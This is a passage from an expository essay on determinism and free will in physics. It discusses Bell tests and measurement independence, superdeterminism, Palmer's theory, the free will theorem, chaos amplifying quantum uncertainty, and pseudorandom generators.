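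The limit of 2 also applies if the hidden variables fix only probabilities, and each photon's result depends on those probabilities, the setting it meets and some local randomness. The source could draw the random numbers in advance and send them with the photons without changing the statistics. This would turn the theory into one with predetermined results, to which the limit already applies.

### What a determinist can give up

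The derivation assumes locality when it gives Bob's photon the same value of B₁ whichever setting Alice uses. Pilot-wave theory is nonlocal, because each particle's velocity depends on where the other one is, so it can reach 2.83 with every result determined. The derivation also assumes that each measurement has only one result, which is not true in many-worlds, so the limit does not apply there.

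Bell's theorem makes determinism harder to reconcile with relativity, but it does not come close to refuting it. Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, use a distinction that the philosopher Jon Jarrett drew in 1984. Bell's locality condition combines parameter independence, which says that Alice's *setting* makes no difference to the probabilities of Bob's results, with outcome independence, which says that Alice's *result* adds no information about Bob's once the settings and the hidden variables are given. A deterministic theory automatically has outcome independence, because the settings and hidden variables already fix every result, so it has to give up parameter independence. Standard quantum mechanics can keep parameter independence and give up outcome independence.

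The other assumption is measurement independence. If λ stands for a pair's hidden variables, and x and y for the two settings, it says that

ρ(λ | x, y) = ρ(λ),

where ρ is the proportion of pairs with a given λ. In other words, the pairs that Alice and Bob measure with any combination of settings are a fair sample of all the pairs. The derivation needs this because the four averages come from four different groups of photons.

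*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) illustrates an unfair sample with a 1936 poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*. Of the 2.4 million voters in the poll, 57 per cent preferred Alf Landon for president, but Franklin Roosevelt won by 62 per cent to 37. The poll was wrong because the people in the sample were much wealthier than voters in general.

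If measurement independence fails, a local theory with predetermined results can reach S = 4. Suppose pairs heading for any of the first three combinations of settings always have +1 for all four results, while pairs heading for the last combination have A₂ = +1 and B₂ = −1. The first three average products are then 1 and the last is −1. Nothing has to travel faster than light if something has already matched the photons to the settings. A weaker correlation between photons and settings is enough to reach 2.83.

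Physicists often call measurement independence the free-choice assumption, but it doesn't require free will or even randomness. Bell wrote that the settings had to be "free variables", meaning inputs that the theory does not determine. A machine could supply them, and they could follow a pattern, as long as the pattern was unrelated to the photons.

### Settings chosen by people

From 2015 onwards, teams in Delft, Boulder, Vienna and Munich ran Bell tests in which a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry one side's setting to the other in time to affect the result there. The results also did not depend on a possibly biased selection of the particles. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) puts the probability that a local theory would have produced data like theirs at between 4 per cent for Delft and about 1 in 10³¹ for Vienna. But the settings came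 from physical devices, and something could have influenced both the devices and the particles a few microseconds before each measurement.

Bell had suggested that human choices might do better, but the experiment was impractical in the 1970s because a person can produce only about three random digits a second and a good test may need millions. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, got enough digits by recruiting about 100,000 people for the BIG Bell Test. On 30 November 2016, players around the world typed zeros and ones into an online game that tried to predict their next digit and gave higher scores to less predictable players. They produced 97,347,490 digits, which set the apparatus in 13 experiments at 12 laboratories on five continents.

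The players' choices were not very random. They typed 0 about 52 per cent of the time, and switched from one digit to the other about 64 per cent of the time, when a fair coin would have switched half the time. This did not spoil the tests, which needed only choices unrelated to the particles. In Vienna, S was 2.639 for photons, and in Zurich it was 2.307 for superconducting circuits, with an uncertainty of about 0.001. When the Vienna team used a quantum random number generator instead of human choices, S was 2.643, a difference smaller than the experimental uncertainty.

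Human choices have the practical disadvantage of being slow. Light could cross the Earth's diameter in 43 milliseconds, much less time than it takes to type a digit and send it to a laboratory. A player's choice could therefore have influenced the distant measurement without anything travelling faster than light. Abellán and colleagues responded by sending the same digits to many laboratories with different equipment, so that any such influence would have had to affect all of them in the right way.

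The paper also argues that the test excludes a common cause of the choices and the results, because people choose freely. A determinist may doubt that they do. If the distant past determined both what the players typed and what the photons would do, the two could be correlated, however free the players felt. Elsewhere the paper concludes more carefully that if human will is free and nothing travels faster than light, then some physical events are intrinsically random. Its statement that the results strongly disagree with causal determinism omits these conditions. Pilot-wave theory is deterministic and predicts the same results.

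### Settings chosen by stars and quasars

Another approach is to base the settings on light from very distant objects. In *Cosmic Bell Test*, Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues (2016) pointed telescopes in Vienna at two stars in different parts of the sky, one for Alice and one for Bob. Alice's apparatus used one setting if the next photon from her star was redder than a certain wavelength, and the other if it was bluer. Bob's apparatus used light from his star in the same way. Each run lasted 179 seconds. Assuming that nothing had altered the photons' colours on the way, the settings were determined when the light left the stars, centuries earlier.

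*Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars* (Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues, 2018) describes a repeat of the experiment on the Canary island of La Palma, using two large telescopes and much older light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. One quasar had emitted its light 12.21 billion years ago, when the universe was less than 2 billion years old.

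| Run | When the light left Alice's and Bob's sources | S |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, first run | about 600 and 1,930 years ago | 2.43 |
| Stars, second run | about 580 and 3,620 years ago | 2.50 |
| Quasars, first pair | 7.78 and 12.21 billion years ago | 2.65 |
| Quasars, second pair | 3.22 and 12.21 billion years ago | 2.63 |

A local theory can still explain the first quasar result, but only if its mechanism began operating at least 7.78 billion years ago, before the Earth existed. The mechanism would have to match the colours of photons leaving a quasar to the properties of photons that a laser on La Palma would later produce. Rauch and colleagues calculate that their experiment excludes such a mechanism from 96 per cent of the region of space and time that could have influenced the result. The star experiment excluded only about 0.00001 per cent.

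The remaining 4 per cent includes the very early universe, and no choice of light source can remove it completely. The regions that could have influenced the two quasars last overlapped 13.15 billion years ago, less than 650 million years after the Big Bang. Rauch and colleagues suggest using the cosmic microwave background next, or even gravitational waves from the early universe, to push the limit back. But if the first state of the universe already contained the right correlations, every later source would inherit them. So would people, whose pasts overlap with those of the photons far more recently.

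### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminism is the proposal that measurement independence fails, so that a local hidden-variable theory can match the predictions of quantum mechanics. Bell wrote in 1990 that in such a theory "the apparent free will of experimenters" would be an illusion, and that he did not expect to see a serious theory of this kind.

Superdeterminism goes well beyond determinism. In an ordinary deterministic world, doctors can toss coins to decide which patients receive a drug, and the two groups will be comparable because the tosses have nothing to do with the patients' health. Pilot-wave theory is deterministic in this ordinary way. Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, illustrates the difference by imagining someone who divides a pack of cards into two face-down piles, apparently at random, and ends up with all the red cards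 in one pile and all the black cards in the other. Anyone who turned the cards over would conclude that the method wasn't random. In a superdeterministic world, the same sorting happens with properties that nobody can see, even though the method has passed every test of randomness.

The correlation might come from the initial state of the universe or from the laws. Waegell and McQueen illustrate the second possibility by imagining invisible goblins that inspect each pair of photons, work out which settings would reveal a departure from quantum mechanics, and tamper with the experimenters' brains so that nobody chooses those settings. The goblins never have to act faster than light. A serious theory would need to replace them with a law of nature that has the same effect.

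The Dutch physicist and Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft set out the best-known proposal in a 2016 book, *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in a definite state, that changes step by step by a fixed rule. 't Hooft suggests that the world is like this at the smallest scale, and that superpositions belong only to our description of it. If Alice had chosen a different setting, the automaton would have had to be in a different state earlier, and that state might also have produced different photons. Many deterministic theories have this consequence. 't Hooft's proposal also requires that the differences always reproduce quantum statistics.

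Not everyone uses the word "superdeterminism" in the same way. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes superdeterminism from theories in which a measurement affects the particles' earlier state, although both violate measurement independence. Waegell and McQueen count every systematic violation of measurement independence as superdeterminism, but they argue that theories with influences from the future need not involve such a violation.

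### Palmer's rational quantum mechanics

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist known for his work on chaos and climate, rejects measurement independence but holds that experimenters choose freely. In his theory, a quantum state exists only relative to measurements for which certain numbers in it are rational (ratios of whole numbers).

Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, explains this with a photon and two half-silvered mirrors. An experimenter can leave the second mirror in place, so that the two paths interfere, or remove it to find out which path the photon took. Let φ be the phase difference between the paths, which depends on their lengths. The theory requires cos φ to be rational when the mirror is in place, and φ itself to be a rational number of degrees when it is removed. Both can be rational only at a few angles, such as 60 degrees (Niven's theorem). If cos φ is exactly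 0.75, for instance, φ is close to 41.41 degrees but is not a rational number of degrees.

No experimenter can set φ exactly. Its value differs slightly from one photon to the next, and Palmer treats this difference as the photon's hidden variable. On his view, someone who left the mirror in place could have removed it, but could not have removed it *and* measured a photon with exactly the same hidden variable. He applies the same reasoning to Bell tests. *Impossible Counterfactuals, Discrete Hilbert Space and Bell's Theorem* (2026) says that experimenters freely choose their settings to a certain accuracy but never control the exact values.

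Nobody controls a setting to infinitely many decimal places, but Waegell and McQueen raise a problem for versions of the theory that Palmer published, partly with colleagues, in 2022 and 2024. If the hidden variables exist before Alice and Bob choose, they make some combinations of settings impossible, so Alice and Bob are not free to choose those combinations. If Alice and Bob can choose any combination, the hidden variables have to depend on both choices, even though the two experimenters are far apart, so the theory is not local. Palmer calls his theory holistic rather than nonlocal and compares it to the idea that an object's inertia depends on distant masses, but this does not remove the dependence on distant choices.

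Unlike superdeterminism in general, Palmer's theory makes a testable prediction. According to the University of Oxford's *Rational quantum mechanics*, in March 2026 he proposed a test using quantum computers, which store information in qubits that can be in superpositions of 0 and 1. In standard theory, a joint state of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ components, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 qubits. In Palmer's theory, the information in the state grows only in proportion to *n*, so beyond a certain size there is less than one bit for each component. He predicts that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, will begin to fail when it entangles a few hundred error-corrected qubits. It would be strong evidence against his theory if the algorithm kept working well beyond that size, while a failure that engineers couldn't explain would be strong evidence against standard quantum mechanics,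 though other theories might explain the failure without denying measurement independence.

Palmer's 2025 paper also uses this physics to defend free will. He thinks that details smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, get their values "just in time", when they are about to affect something larger, rather than at the Big Bang. In his view, some of these details eventually influence the noise in a person's brain, and the person's experience controls how much difference the noise makes.

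If a woman has thought over a job offer abroad many times and leaned towards accepting 40 per cent of the time, then in Palmer's model her brain sets a control parameter to 0.4, and newly arrived details decide whether she accepts. He shows how fixed rules can do this. Her past selects the rule, and new binary digits determine its answer. With two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a rule that gives yes only if both are 1 does so a quarter of the time. A rule that gives yes if the first is 1 does so half the time, and one that gives yes if at least one is 1 does so three quarters of the time. Longer strings of digits allow finer steps in probability.

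Palmer concludes that determinism does not imply that the Big Bang settled our decisions. But if the digits that settle Tuesday's decision have no values on Monday, Monday's complete state and the laws do not determine the decision, and the model is indeterministic by the usual definition. It resembles Gisin's proposal about digits that have no value yet. Palmer could instead say that the digits have their values timelessly. Then something fixes the decision, but the woman has no more influence over it than over the Big Bang. In both cases her experience gives her a 40 per cent chance of accepting, and the luck objection applies to whatever then settles whether she accepts. The model is more useful for explaining why a brain might rely on noise when reasons are hard to compare.

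### Whether superdeterminism undermines experiments

In 1976 Shimony, Horne and Clauser objected that anyone can explain away any experiment by supposing that a hidden factor controlled the apparently random choices. If scientists took such explanations seriously, they would have to give up discovering laws by experiment. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has made the same objection. Suppose every mouse exposed to cigarette smoke in a laboratory gets cancer, while the other mice stay healthy. This is evidence that smoke causes cancer only if the exposed mice were not already different from the rest. A superdeterminist who says that random selection can fail in Bell tests has to explain why it can be trusted in the mouse experiment.

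The philosophers Augustin Baas and Baptiste Le Bihan add that a theory in which random selection failed in general would undermine itself. The evidence for quantum mechanics comes from experiments, so if experiments mislead us, we have no reason to look for a theory that reproduces their results.

Superdeterminists reply that the failure is limited to measurements on entangled particles. Waegell and McQueen accept that this is consistent. The same series of coin tosses could divide patients fairly in a drug trial and still match the hidden variables in a Bell test, because the two cases involve different properties. The initial state of the universe does not have to be complicated either. Gerardo Ciepielewski, Elias Okon and Daniel Sudarsky constructed a model in which every point of space contains an internal universe that obeys pilot-wave theory. If all the internal universes start out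 the same, the hidden variables at any point contain information about the settings everywhere.

So superdeterminism does not make science impossible. But showing that an exception is consistent is much easier than giving a reason for it, and the inventors of the model with a universe at every point do not regard it as a serious competitor. Waegell and McQueen call superdeterminism "pre-scientific" because its supporters have so far produced mainly simple models and no compelling test. This seems fair. Determinists already have a worked-out theory in pilot-wave theory, which does not cast doubt on random sampling, so the only reason to prefer superdeterminism is a strong attachment to locality.

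### Whether it limits experimenters more than determinism does

Baas and Le Bihan think that superdeterminism is no worse for free will than any other deterministic theory, so a compatibilist can accept it. Waegell and McQueen disagree. Suppose Alice measures a pair of photons with one setting and believes that she could have measured the same pair with another. On the classical compatibilist account, her belief is true if she would have done so had she wanted to. In an ordinary deterministic world, she would have. In a superdeterministic world, her belief is false because, if she had wanted the other setting, a different pair would have arrived or the laws would have stopped her.

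The same conclusion follows if abilities are like dispositions, as Vihvelin and Smith think, because the laws allow no situation in which Alice uses the other setting on that pair. On Frankfurt's account, however, Alice acts freely if she acts on a desire that she wants to act on, whatever would have happened otherwise. Waegell and McQueen therefore claim only that compatibilism does not automatically make superdeterminism harmless.

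How serious the limit is depends on how the correlation arises. If the photons would have been different had Alice chosen the other setting, she can still turn the dial either way, and she lacks only the ability to apply both settings to photons she can't tell apart. This is hardly a loss of free will. It would be more disturbing if something interfered with her brain to stop her choosing certain settings, as the goblins do. That resembles the scientists' control of a man's brain in Pereboom's manipulation argument, and it should worry a compatibilist who thinks such control removes responsibility.

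### The free will theorem

The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen drew a more dramatic conclusion from similar experiments. Conway and Kochen, in *The Free Will Theorem*, first published in 2006, argued that if experimenters have even "a modicum of free will", then so do elementary particles. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, gave a stronger version that relies on three axioms:

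- SPIN: for a certain kind of particle, measuring the square of its spin along three perpendicular directions always gives 1, 0 and 1 in some order.
- TWIN: two such particles can be prepared so that they always give the same answer when measured along the same direction.
- MIN: if the particles are far enough apart, each experimenter can freely choose what to measure, and neither choice affects the other particle's answer.

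Alice measures her particle along three perpendicular directions, chosen from 40 such sets, while Bob measures his along one of 33 directions. Conway and Kochen then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the past, together with the choice of measurement, determines each particle's answer.
2. By MIN, the answer that Bob's particle would give along each of the 33 directions does not depend on Alice's choice. Each direction therefore has a fixed answer, 0 or 1.
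3. By TWIN, Alice's particle must give the same answers along the same directions.
4. By SPIN, any three perpendicular directions must have two 1s and one 0.
5. There is no way to assign 0s and 1s to the 33 directions that satisfies this.

The impossibility in the last step is a version of a theorem that Kochen and Ernst Specker proved in 1967. The argument does not use statistics, unlike the CHSH inequality, which concerns averages.

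In the theorem, an experimenter's choice is "free" if it is not a function of the past, that is, if nothing earlier determines it. The particle's response is free in the same sense. The theorem therefore means that if its axioms hold and certain human choices are undetermined, certain particle responses are undetermined too.

*Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates this as a conflict between determinism, parameter independence, freedom of choice and the experimental results. Pilot-wave theory avoids the conflict by giving up parameter independence, and superdeterminism by giving up freedom of choice. Goldstein and colleagues point out that Bell had already shown that no deterministic theory can keep the other three.

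Conway and Kochen also claimed, wrongly, that adding chance to a theory would not save it. They argued that all the random numbers could be drawn in advance, with a separate list of results for each of the 40 × 33, or 1,320, combinations of measurements. But Goldstein and colleagues show that using the right list would make each particle's result depend on both experimenters' choices, which MIN forbids. If chance operates only when the measurements take place, the probabilities on each side can stay the same whatever the other experimenter does. Indeterministic theories can therefore satisfy all three axioms, as standard quantum mechanics does.

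The theorem assumes that people's choices are undetermined and draws a conclusion about particles, so it does not show that people have free will. Conway and Kochen accept that a determinist can consistently say that the experimenters' choices were fixed "from the dawn of time". They still describe compatibilism as unnecessary now that physics is no longer deterministic, but few compatibilists today rely on determinism being true.

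Conway and Kochen also suggest that the freedom of particles explains our own. They deny that this freedom is mere randomness, since the measurement results for the two particles are correlated in a way that ordinary coin tosses could not be. But the correlation gives neither particle control over its result, or a reason to produce one result rather than another. An undetermined choice can also lack both. The quantum random number generator in Vienna produced settings that were free in Conway and Kochen's sense, if standard quantum mechanics is right, but nobody would hold it responsible for them.

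## Chaos and the difference between undetermined and unpredictable

Nobody could have predicted the digits that the quantum generator in Vienna produced, and if standard quantum mechanics is right, nothing determined them either. But an outcome can be completely fixed and still be unpredictable. The millionth digit of π is fixed, yet someone who has never looked it up has only a one in ten chance of guessing it. Chaotic systems are very hard to predict because even the smallest error about their present state eventually ruins a forecast. A better argument for connecting chaos to free will is that chaos can amplify quantum events until they have visible effects. Some writers have instead concluded that chaos makes room for free will in a deterministic world.

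### Doubling a number

The doubling map is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Starting from 0.37, it gives 0.74, then 0.48 (from 1.48), then 0.96, 0.92, 0.84 and so on. It is the binary version of the digit-shifting rule that Gisin uses, since doubling a number written in binary moves every digit one place to the left. Each number has exactly one successor, so the starting number fixes the whole sequence.

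Now suppose that someone takes the starting number to be 0.370 when it is really 0.371.

| Step | From 0.370 | From 0.371 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.680 | 0.744 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.976 | 0.256 |

The error doubles at every step, and after about ten steps the forecast is worthless. Even an initial error of 10⁻³⁴ grows to 2ⁿ × 10⁻³⁴ after *n* steps, which reaches 1 when *n* is about 113. Making the first measurement a million times more precise would add only about 20 steps.

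The rate of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two states start a small distance d₀ apart, then after *n* steps their distance is roughly

dₙ = d₀ e^(λn).

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. In most systems the growth is uneven and λ is an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of an uncertainty that changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps. It shrinks at the third step but grows 32-fold overall, an average factor of 2 per step.

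Scientists usually treat a positive Lyapunov exponent as the sign of chaos, but exponential growth in small errors is not enough. Repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1 makes small errors grow exponentially, but the number just keeps getting larger. A chaotic system also keeps returning to a limited range of states, as the doubling map does whenever it drops the whole part of a number.

The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made chaos famous in 1963 with a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

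dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = rx − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − bz

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid circulates, *y* and *z* describe temperature differences within it, and σ, *r* and *b* are constants. For some values of the constants, the circulation never settles into a repeating pattern, and two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different motions.

The atmosphere behaves similarly, so forecasters run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in Washington in 30 per cent of the runs, they may announce a 30 per cent chance of rain. Each run can be deterministic, in which case the percentage reflects the forecasters' incomplete knowledge of the atmosphere's current state.

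### From chaos to freedom

The physicist James Crutchfield suggested that a chaotic process in the brain might enlarge small fluctuations into thoughts, some of which are decisions. No Choice Musings' *Chaos and free will* quotes him calling chaos "a mechanism that allows for free will" even if the laws of nature are deterministic.

The best argument that chaos leaves a person's future open is about the limits of knowledge. If a woman's brain is chaotic, more precise measurements only delay the moment when forecasts of her behaviour fail. Nobody could measure her brain perfectly, because measuring would disturb it and because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the information required would eventually exceed what the universe can store. Nobody in the world could therefore work out all her decisions before she makes them, so one might conclude that her future is open in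 the only sense that could matter to her.

The premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because predictability depends on what observers can find out, while determinism depends on what the state of the world and the laws entail. In the doubling map, the starting number fixes the 113th step whether or not anyone knows enough of its digits to calculate that step. Prediction plays no part in van Inwagen's consequence argument. Nobody could ever know the remote past in full detail, but that doesn't give anyone a choice about it.

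Eminent scientists have confused being undetermined with being unpredictable. Allori and Bricmont cite the mathematician James Lighthill, who said in a lecture to the Royal Society for the 300th anniversary of Newton's *Principia* that research after 1960 had refuted earlier beliefs about the determinism of Newtonian systems. He meant research on chaos, which shows only that such systems can be unpredictable.

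John Polkinghorne, a physicist who became an Anglican priest, argued in 1989 that chaotic systems are open to influences that physics leaves out. The equations of chaos do not support this, because they give every exact state a single future. Polkinghorne could reply that real systems have no exact state. If the later digits of a quantity have no values yet, as Gisin proposes, then repeated doubling produces an open future. But the openness then comes from the missing digits, and a determinist will deny that any digits are missing.

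In *Determined*, Robert Sapolsky criticises the argument from chaos. According to a summary by Shortform, a publisher of book guides, he says its supporters mistake the unpredictable for the undetermined and treat an unknown cause as no cause. The summary illustrates the first mistake with a shuffled pack of cards, in which the top card is settled although nobody knows which card it is.

Both criticisms are correct. But Sapolsky also treats it as a basic point of chaos theory that every event has a definite cause, which chaos theory cannot establish. The equations are deterministic because scientists wrote them that way. Whether the real atmosphere is deterministic is a separate question, and sometimes one research group models a system with deterministic equations while another models the same system with random ones.

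Chaos might still reassure someone who fears that a scientist could read all of next year's choices from a brain scan, but unpredictability may have little to do with freedom. Nora's friend can be 99 per cent sure that she will get up to drive him to the airport, and nobody would call her less free for being reliable.

### Eight collisions

The argument is much stronger if the fluctuations that chaos enlarges are themselves undetermined. Kane's account of the businesswoman's inner conflict relies on this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general form the sensitive dependence argument. Because of the uncertainty principle, a system's state lies at best within a small region of possible positions and momenta. In a chaotic system, paths that begin within this region move apart exponentially and eventually lead to visibly different results, and the earlier state did not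 determine which would occur.

How long this takes depends on the system. A billiard table with a rounded obstacle is a standard example of chaos, because a curved surface sends two slightly different paths off at noticeably different angles, while a straight cushion does not. Colliding balls have the same effect. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty determines which ball hits which.

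Suppose that balls of radius *r* and mass *m* travel at speed *v* and cover a distance *l* between collisions. If a ball's position is uncertain by *a*, its sideways momentum must be uncertain by at least ħ/2a, so the ball also drifts by an uncertain amount on its way to the next collision. A smaller *a* makes the drift larger. The best compromise still leaves the point of impact uncertain by

Δb = 2√(ħl/mv).

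For a ball of 0.16 kilograms that travels 1 metre at 1 metre per second, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, less than a tenth of the radius of a proton. Each collision then multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r. With a radius of 2.9 centimetres, that is a factor of about 70:

- after 4 collisions, the uncertainty is about a millionth of a millimetre
- after 6, about 6 thousandths of a millimetre
- after 7, about 0.4 millimetres
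- after 8, about 3 centimetres, the radius of a ball

By then, quantum uncertainty affects which ball takes part in the next collision. The calculation ignores friction, and real balls would probably stop rolling first. Gas molecules don't stop, and they are so light that quantum uncertainty affects their collisions with hardly any amplification by chaos. In air, the initial uncertainty is about 18 times the radius of a molecule, so which molecules collide is uncertain from the beginning. Albrecht and Phillips reach a similar result for water.

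They extend the argument to a coin tossed by hand. For a coin 1 centimetre across and typical hand and flick speeds, a one-millisecond timing error in the nerves changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails. They attribute this error to the random motion of water molecules, which they consider quantum in origin. They offer this only as a plausibility argument, and the claim about nerves needs separate evidence.

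Albrecht and Phillips think that every successful use of probability to describe physical randomness has a quantum source. If so, and if quantum chance is real, most things people call random in everyday life are undetermined as well as unpredictable. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested a bet on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only if someone chose the digit's position independently of its value, and that this independence comes from quantum noise in the person or device that chose it. Their claim is hard to verify, but the estimates for billiards and air do not depend on it.

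According to Shortform, Sapolsky objects that quantum events are so numerous that they cancel out in anything large enough to see. This explains well why the pressure in a tyre is steady, since pressure is an average over an enormous number of molecules. It does not apply to a result that depends on one particular path. The ball's initial uncertainty grows 70-fold at each of the eight collisions, and nothing averages it out.

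### Three black holes

Gravity can enlarge differences in the same way. When three bodies of similar mass attract one another at close range, they usually follow complicated paths until one escapes and leaves the other two in orbit. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated 1,212 such systems, all starting from rest. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed all the velocities and ran it for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a perfect calculation would return the bodies to their starting places. At ordinary computer precision, about half of the systems failed to return because chaos had enlarged the rounding errors.

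Greater precision helped only slowly. If ε is the size of the error allowed in the calculation, the share of systems that failed to return was about

1.4 × ε^0.029,

so halving the failures required roughly ten more decimal places. Boekholt and colleagues then considered three black holes, each with a million times the Sun's mass, about 3 light years apart. That distance is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths. The Planck length is the scale at which many physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to break down. With ε at 10⁻⁵¹, the formula gives 5 per cent. In up to one such system in twenty, therefore, a difference smaller than the Planck length would grow to the size of the whole system.

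Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) had expected three-body systems that start from rest to be the most chaotic, because the bodies fall almost straight towards one another. But in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, they found that the share of black-hole trios in which a Planck-length difference grows to the size of the system rises to about 30 per cent if the black holes also have sideways motion. The share is 37 per cent for trios of asteroids and 49 per cent for grains of dust, because the difference has less far to grow in a smaller system.

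*Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations in which different bodies escaped even when neighbouring starting positions were only 1/320 of a Planck length apart. However, some groups of neighbouring starts all led to the same outcome. Across the full range of starting positions, about 37 per cent belonged to regular regions like these, where a tiny disturbance makes no visible difference. In a chaotic pendulum, the effect of a photon fades if it strikes when neighbouring paths are converging, and friction can also remove small differences. One therefore has to show that a system enlarges the right disturbance at the right time, not just that it is chaotic somewhere.

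*On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) treats differences smaller than the Planck length as random and concludes that large-scale motion can be random too. Its simulations do not establish this, because they use Newton's deterministic laws, which give every exact starting position one outcome, and the researchers introduced the small differences themselves. Nobody knows whether positions are indefinite at that scale.

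Ordinary quantum mechanics gives a better reason to expect chance in such systems. For one of these black holes, the formula for the billiard balls gives an uncertainty of about 10⁻²⁹ metres, or hundreds of thousands of Planck lengths, over the roughly 25,000 years it takes to cross the system.

Boekholt and Portegies Zwart note that the pull of other bodies in the universe usually disturbs three-body systems more than a shift of one Planck length would. A spectator's breath also moves a billiard ball much further than 10⁻¹⁷ metres. These larger disturbances matter most for prediction, but the quantum differences still matter for determinism. If God replayed a long, frictionless game of billiards with every breath exactly as before, quantum chance alone could still produce a different game.

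### One state that spreads

A more fundamental objection is that the Schrödinger equation does not make quantum states move apart. For any two states of the same system, it keeps the distance between them constant:

‖ψ₁(t) − ψ₂(t)‖ = ‖ψ₁(0) − ψ₂(0)‖.

Two quantum states that are nearly identical now will always be nearly identical, whereas the two columns of numbers in the doubling map diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Chaos* explains that a Lyapunov exponent cannot be defined for quantum states in the usual way.

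This rules out a careless version of the argument, in which two slightly different quantum states lead to very different futures, but Albrecht and Phillips follow a single state. At first its wave function covers a tiny range of possible points of impact. After eight collisions it has spread into a superposition of games in which different balls have hit one another. The equation allows this spreading, and chaos makes it fast. The time required depends on the logarithm of Planck's constant, so the smallness of quantum effects delays the spreading much less than one might expect, just as extra decimal places add only a few steps to a forecast of the doubling map.

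The Schrödinger equation does not single out one of these games, so whether the visible result is undetermined depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. If collapse is real and random, one game occurs at random, and chaos has amplified indeterminism from 10⁻¹⁷ metres to the size of a billiard ball. If many-worlds is true, every game in the superposition occurs in some branch.

In pilot-wave theory, the particles' starting positions determine which game takes place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that sensitive dependence is easy to find in the particles' paths. The ninth collision was settled before the first, but the players could never learn the starting positions precisely enough to predict it.

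## Whether observation can tell a determined process from a random one

If pilot-wave theory is true, the starting positions of the particles settle a long game of billiards before it begins, yet the late collisions would look like chance to the players. It is similarly difficult to tell whether any process is determined or random when people can only watch it from outside, and this includes the behaviour of animals and other people. To show that a record of outcomes came from chance, one has to show that it looks random and also exclude determined processes that would have produced a similar record.

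### Coin tosses from a formula

Computers usually get their "random" numbers from formulas called pseudorandom generators. One that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986 is simple enough to run by hand. Multiply two prime numbers, say 11 and 19, to get 209. Choose a starting number, called the seed, say 3. Then keep squaring the current number and taking the remainder after division by 209. The first steps give 3² = 9, then 9² = 81, then 81² = 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 82. Continuing in this way gives

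9, 81, 82, 36, 42, 92, 104, 157, 196, 169, 137, 168.

If odd numbers count as heads and even numbers as tails, the output is

H H T T T T T H T H H T.

The seed and the formula fix all these results, but someone who saw only the heads and tails would have little reason to suspect it. Someone who saw the numbers and knew about 209 could calculate each one from the one before. The toy version also has an obvious weakness, because the series returns to 9 after 168 and so repeats every twelve tosses.

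In serious use, the two primes have hundreds of digits each, and a well-chosen series will not repeat in any practical length of time. Mathematicians have proved that an efficient method for predicting the next toss noticeably better than guessing would also yield an efficient way to find the two primes, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that if no efficient method can predict a generator's next toss, no efficient test can distinguish its output from real coin tosses. So an observer with limited computing power and no access to the seed has no known efficient way to tell the series from fair coin tosses.

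The limit on computing power is essential. Suppose a generator turns a seed of 200 binary digits into 1,000 tosses. It can produce at most 2²⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records. An observer who could try every seed would find one that fits the generator's record, whereas the chance that some seed would fit 1,000 real coin tosses is at most 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. Detecting this difference seems to take far too long to be practical.

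Nobody has proved that finding the seed must take so long. Checking whether a proposed seed produces a given record is easy, so finding one belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P equals NP, every such problem can also be solved reasonably fast, and no pseudorandom generator is secure. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question is open. Even a proof that they differ might not establish that secure generators exist, because a secure generator requires a problem that is hard in typical cases, not only in the worst ones. A large quantum computer could also break the Blum–Blum–Shub generator by using Shor's algorithm to find its primes.

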